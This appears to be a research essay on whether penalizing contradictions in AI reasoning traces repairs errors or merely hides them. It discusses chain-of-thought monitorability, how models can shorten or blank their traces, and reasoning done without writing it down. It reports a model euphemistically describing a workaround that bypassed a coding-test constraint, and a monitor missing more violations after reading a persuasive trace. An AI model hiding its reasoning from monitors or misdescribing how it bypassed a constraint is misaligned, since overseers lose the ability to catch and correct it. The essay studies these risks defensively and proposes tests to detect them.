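> *After training:* There are some boxes. The rest stay in them.

An NLI classifier that looks for contradictions would not flag the second version. The closest evidence again comes from Astra, which often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization in a test called Impossible Coding Tasks, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment. The example shows that a trace can become less explicit about a problem, but the idea that a contradiction penalty would have this effect is still a guess, like the worry about empty answers in the φ framework.

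Short traces avoid contradictions too, because one claim has nothing to conflict with:

Before training, the model wrote, "12 boxes hold 96 jars. After the sale, 15 boxes hold 76. Answer: 76." After training, it wrote, "76 remain. Answer: 76."

False alarms add to the incentive to write shorter traces, because they multiply with length. There is good evidence that shorter traces are harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's loss of monitorability to shorter traces that often omitted or weakened the evidence, and more of Astra's traces were empty or nearly empty. But OpenAI has not disclosed any training of Astra on a contradiction penalty, so how much a penalty would shorten traces is unknown. Anyone who reports a lower inconsistency rate should also report the change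 in trace length.

The hardest case to detect is one in which the conflict stays in the model's computation and only the written evidence disappears:

Before training, the written reasoning is "12 boxes go into the sum. The rest stay in the 15 boxes. Answer: 76." After training, it is "12 boxes go into the sum. Answer: 76."

The new trace would read the same whether the model had stopped making the mistake about 15 boxes or would still answer 15 if someone asked about the boxes separately.

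Models can do some work without writing it down. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, but its answer was correct. Astra could do a much wider range of tasks without a trace than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of such tasks, measured in time, may have grown about tenfold.

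This ability has limits, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do the reasoning a task requires while hiding it in unrelated text. Unwritten conflicts are therefore most plausible on questions the model can answer with little reasoning. The idea that a penalty pushes conflicts out of the trace and into unwritten reasoning is still a hypothesis.

Changes in model design could lead models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

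### From penalized thoughts to penalized contradictions

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model's unwanted thoughts can remove them from its written reasoning without removing the behaviour. This is the main reason to worry about any reward based on written reasoning, but it applies only partly to contradictions.

A written plan to cheat is evidence of cheating, and deleting the plan does not stop the cheating. A contradiction, however, is itself a fault in the reasoning, and a model can remove it by reasoning better. If the model had counted the boxes correctly, step 7 of the jar log would have read 12 and no detector would have flagged it.

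The penalty is the same in both cases, whether the model repairs a step or leaves it out. The task reward can't favour the repair either if the answer was already right, as in the jar log, or if the problem has no answer key. The model then tends to learn whichever of the two responses it already produces more often.

The 2025 finding therefore shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen with contradictions. The four-way counts for CORA don't show how often either, because they measure whether traces agree with answers, and a well-hidden conflict would count as agreement.

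### Models that cannot follow instructions about their traces

Some counter-evidence comes from *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026), which introduced a test suite called CoT-Control. The suite takes problems from existing benchmarks and adds an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. If a model can't keep a word out of its trace when told to, it seems unlikely to be good at keeping out evidence of its mistakes.

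OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that then-current frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The same models followed similar instructions about their final outputs 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

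Reinforcement learning seemed to help by lowering scores. OpenAI found that the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on math problems with checkable answers. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

However, a model that fails to change its trace when instructed might still change it under training pressure. To follow the instruction, the model has to use the weights it already has, whereas training changes the weights. The model doesn't need to understand or intend this change, but it does need to produce the rewarded kind of trace occasionally.

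Suppose a model leaves a contradiction out of its trace by chance in 5% of attempts. This is about how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions like the one to avoid the word "chromosome", as the ICML version of the CoT-Control paper reports. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one leaves the contradiction out is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

If exactly one of the eight attempts makes the omission and all eight have the same answer, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. About a third of the groups would therefore push the model towards omission, and this share would grow as omission became more common. At a rate of 0.3%, only about one group in 42 would contain such an attempt, but a long training run has thousands of groups.

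OLMo's falling score doesn't contradict this, because its training rewarded right answers, not control over the trace. The result shows what happens when nothing rewards that control. In a comment on their post, one of the CoT-Control researchers suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high score might come from training pressure on its traces, and that newer Claude models might score lower because they had more reinforcement learning.

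### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's newest model scored much higher. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI measured controllability of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Comparing traces of similar length matters because longer ones are harder to control. Astra could write a correct solution in alternating upper and lower case, while GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace on that task discussing whether to comply.

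Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, while OLMo's fell. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it didn't directly grade the traces to any significant extent, and it doesn't think the architecture explains the difference. As controllability rose, Astra also got better at working without a trace, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the rise.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November follow-up, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. Better base models and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a written trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

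OpenAI said when it released Astra that the model's monitorability had fallen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that preserving the ability to monitor traces is a core goal of the company's research, and that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on traces. However, Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions and outputs alone, and in most of the tests monitors still did better when they could read the trace. OpenAI also judged Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

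On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One of its guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. This extends an ongoing commitment, which OpenAI described in March, not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models. These are OpenAI's statements about its own practice, not findings from an outside audit.

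A contradiction detector that reads the trace and sets the reward is this kind of automated grader. Under the guideline, a developer could not train a frontier model with CORA or MAPO as described. The guideline would allow a detector that reads only the final response, or one that reads traces but doesn't affect the reward.

### Telling repaired errors from hidden ones

Four tests can help distinguish between the two explanations for a lower inconsistency rate. Each needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the penalty, because ordinary training also changes accuracy and style.

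| Test | If training repaired the errors | If training hid them | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against an answer key | Questions that used to produce contradictions have more right answers | Contradictions fall but accuracy on those questions doesn't rise | The answers may already have been right |
| A detector not used in training | Both detectors find fewer contradictions | Only the training detector does | Vague, short or rewritten traces can pass both |
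| The disputed fact in a fresh context | Separate answers agree with the trace and with the truth | Separate answers conflict as often as before | The model may repeat the same mistake everywhere |
| An altered trace | The answer changes with the trace, or the model openly corrects the alteration | The answer stays the same without explanation | The model may not need a trace for this question |

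Checking answers against the answer key is the most important test, but experimenters should do this for the questions that used to produce contradictions, not just for the whole benchmark. Suppose the comparison model contradicts itself on 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. If the penalized model gets 80 of them right, it has corrected many of the errors. If it still gets 60 right but no longer contradicts itself, the penalty has changed only the traces. The answer key can't show whether the new traces are better or only tidier.

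The second detector should not have supplied the first one's labels, as GPT-5 did for CORA. Human readers or a program that calculates the correct intermediate values would be a more independent check. A person could also count the definite claims in each trace, which would expose vague and very short ones.

In the fresh-context test, experimenters take a fact from the trace and ask about it in a new conversation. In the jar problem, they would ask how many boxes there are if 4 crates hold 3 boxes each. Suppose the model answers 15 in 10% of attempts before training. If 15 disappears from the traces after training but still turns up in 10% of the answers in new conversations, the model has stopped writing the conflict down without resolving it. The test should also use facts that didn't appear in training, because a developer could teach the model to give matching answers to familiar questions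 without improving anything else.

The altered-trace test checks whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or trace. The experimenters change "12 boxes" to "15 boxes" in the trace, adjust the steps that follow, and have the model answer immediately. If the model relies on the trace, it should answer 100. If it still answers 76, it may have solved the problem without the trace.

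Another explanation is that the model noticed the false number. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recover from planted mistakes, so the experimenters should also let the model continue writing. A correction in the text would suggest that the written reasoning still affects the answer, while an unexplained return to 76 would suggest that it mostly doesn't. The test works best on problems that the model can't solve without writing a trace.

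A convincing repair would show up in several of these tests. For example, a trace rewritten to fit a wrong answer could pass the second detector but would fail against the answer key. If the model still has a conflict but no longer writes it down, accuracy might not change, though fresh questions would reveal the conflict.

### The case for training on traces

Traces change even when developers don't reward them directly, because the reward for the answer also affects them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, ordinary GRPO made traces and answers agree less often. Astra became harder to monitor even though OpenAI believes it applied no significant direct pressure to the model's traces. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues more optimistically that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve monitorability as a side effect, but Astra's case suggests that developers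 can't count on this.

The best evidence for intervening comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They added a stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a trace *T* and an output *Y* on a given prompt is

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers the jar problem with 76 half the time and 100 half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reading a trace that always reveals the answer removes the full bit, while reading one about sunlight and a mug removes none of it.

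Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose traces had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with ordinary traces, the reward made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the answer. Agreement between traces and outputs also rose across the settings. Because the reward needs neither labels nor a monitor, there is no particular detector that the model could learn to satisfy.

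This is evidence that training on traces can make them more useful. But a trace that leads clearly to 100 is just as informative as one that leads clearly to 76, so the reward doesn't favour the truth. It also gives the model no reason to remove the 15 boxes from the jar log if the answer is already predictable. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, H(Y) is zero and there is no information left to reward. The results support training for informative traces more than they support penalizing contradictions, which a model can easily avoid by writing less.

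The argument against the penalty is strongest for models whose reasoning traces developers rely on for safety. If the penalty hides problems, the developer loses a source of evidence and may not notice, because the penalty has removed the usual sign of trouble. The risk is smaller for a model that solves maths problems with known answers and has no access to tools. The developer can check that model's answers and calculate many of the intermediate values.

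### Alternatives to a penalty on the trace

A developer can limit the penalty to contradictions in the final response, which is all that the judge in *Beyond Correctness* reads. The model can then write anything in the hidden trace, including useful self-corrections, without penalty, but the judge will miss bad reasoning when the response consists only of "76".

The separation isn't complete, because the same weights produce both the trace and the response, and a habit learned in one could spread to the other. The large gap between control over outputs and control over traces in CoT-Control suggests that models of that period handled the two quite differently, but newer models may not. Even so, this option avoids directly rewarding a model for making its trace look clean.

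Developers can also use contradictions in logs for diagnosis and keep them out of the reward. If many traces confuse the number of boxes before and after a delivery, the developer can write better training problems about changing quantities and check the answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, which is a similar use of traces as evidence. Developers still put some pressure on the traces if they repeatedly choose the model version with the fewest contradictions, but choosing one of 16 saved versions applies much less pressure than rewarding every trace in a training run.

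*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would keep the trace in training but base the total reward only on the task result. The reviewer, made up of one or more separate models, would then read the trace and direct that reward to the steps that helped solve the problem. In the jar log, the steps that use 12 boxes would receive credit and the idle remark about 15 would receive none. A trace that is consistent but wrong would also receive nothing, which is an advantage over rewards for agreement. In another version, the reviewer removes the irrelevant steps and the model trains on the edited trace.

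The proposal's central claim is that faithful traces let the reviewer assign credit accurately, so models that write them should learn faster. It also claims that a model gains nothing by fooling the reviewer, because the total reward stays fixed. To keep it fixed, the program would have to divide a set sum across the trace. If it instead gave a set amount for every token of every useful-looking step, longer traces could receive more reward.

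Even with a fixed sum, the reviewer still chooses which sentences become more likely. If the model reached its answer some other way, the reviewer could mistake a neat justification for the step that solved the problem, and training would reinforce it. The plan is to start with maths word problems and measure accuracy, trace length and agreement between reviewers. There are no reported results, so the claim that the method encourages faithful reasoning is untested. An altered-trace test would help, because reviewers can agree on an explanation that is plausible but false.

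Finally, a product can show the conflict to the user. For the jar log, it could add a note that the reasoning gives 12 boxes in one place and 15 in another, and that the answer uses 12. The user can then check the count, or the program can ask the model to solve the problem again. Showing the conflict requires no change to the model's weights and keeps the contradiction available as a warning. However, users will also see false alarms, and they will ignore the notes if too many are wrong.

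The trace can also mislead the person or model reviewing it. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The number of records is not public, OpenAI did not explain why detection fell, and models from one family may share blind spots. A sensible design would have the reviewer check the actions or the answer before seeing the trace, so that a persuasive explanation can't make the reviewer less suspicious during that check.
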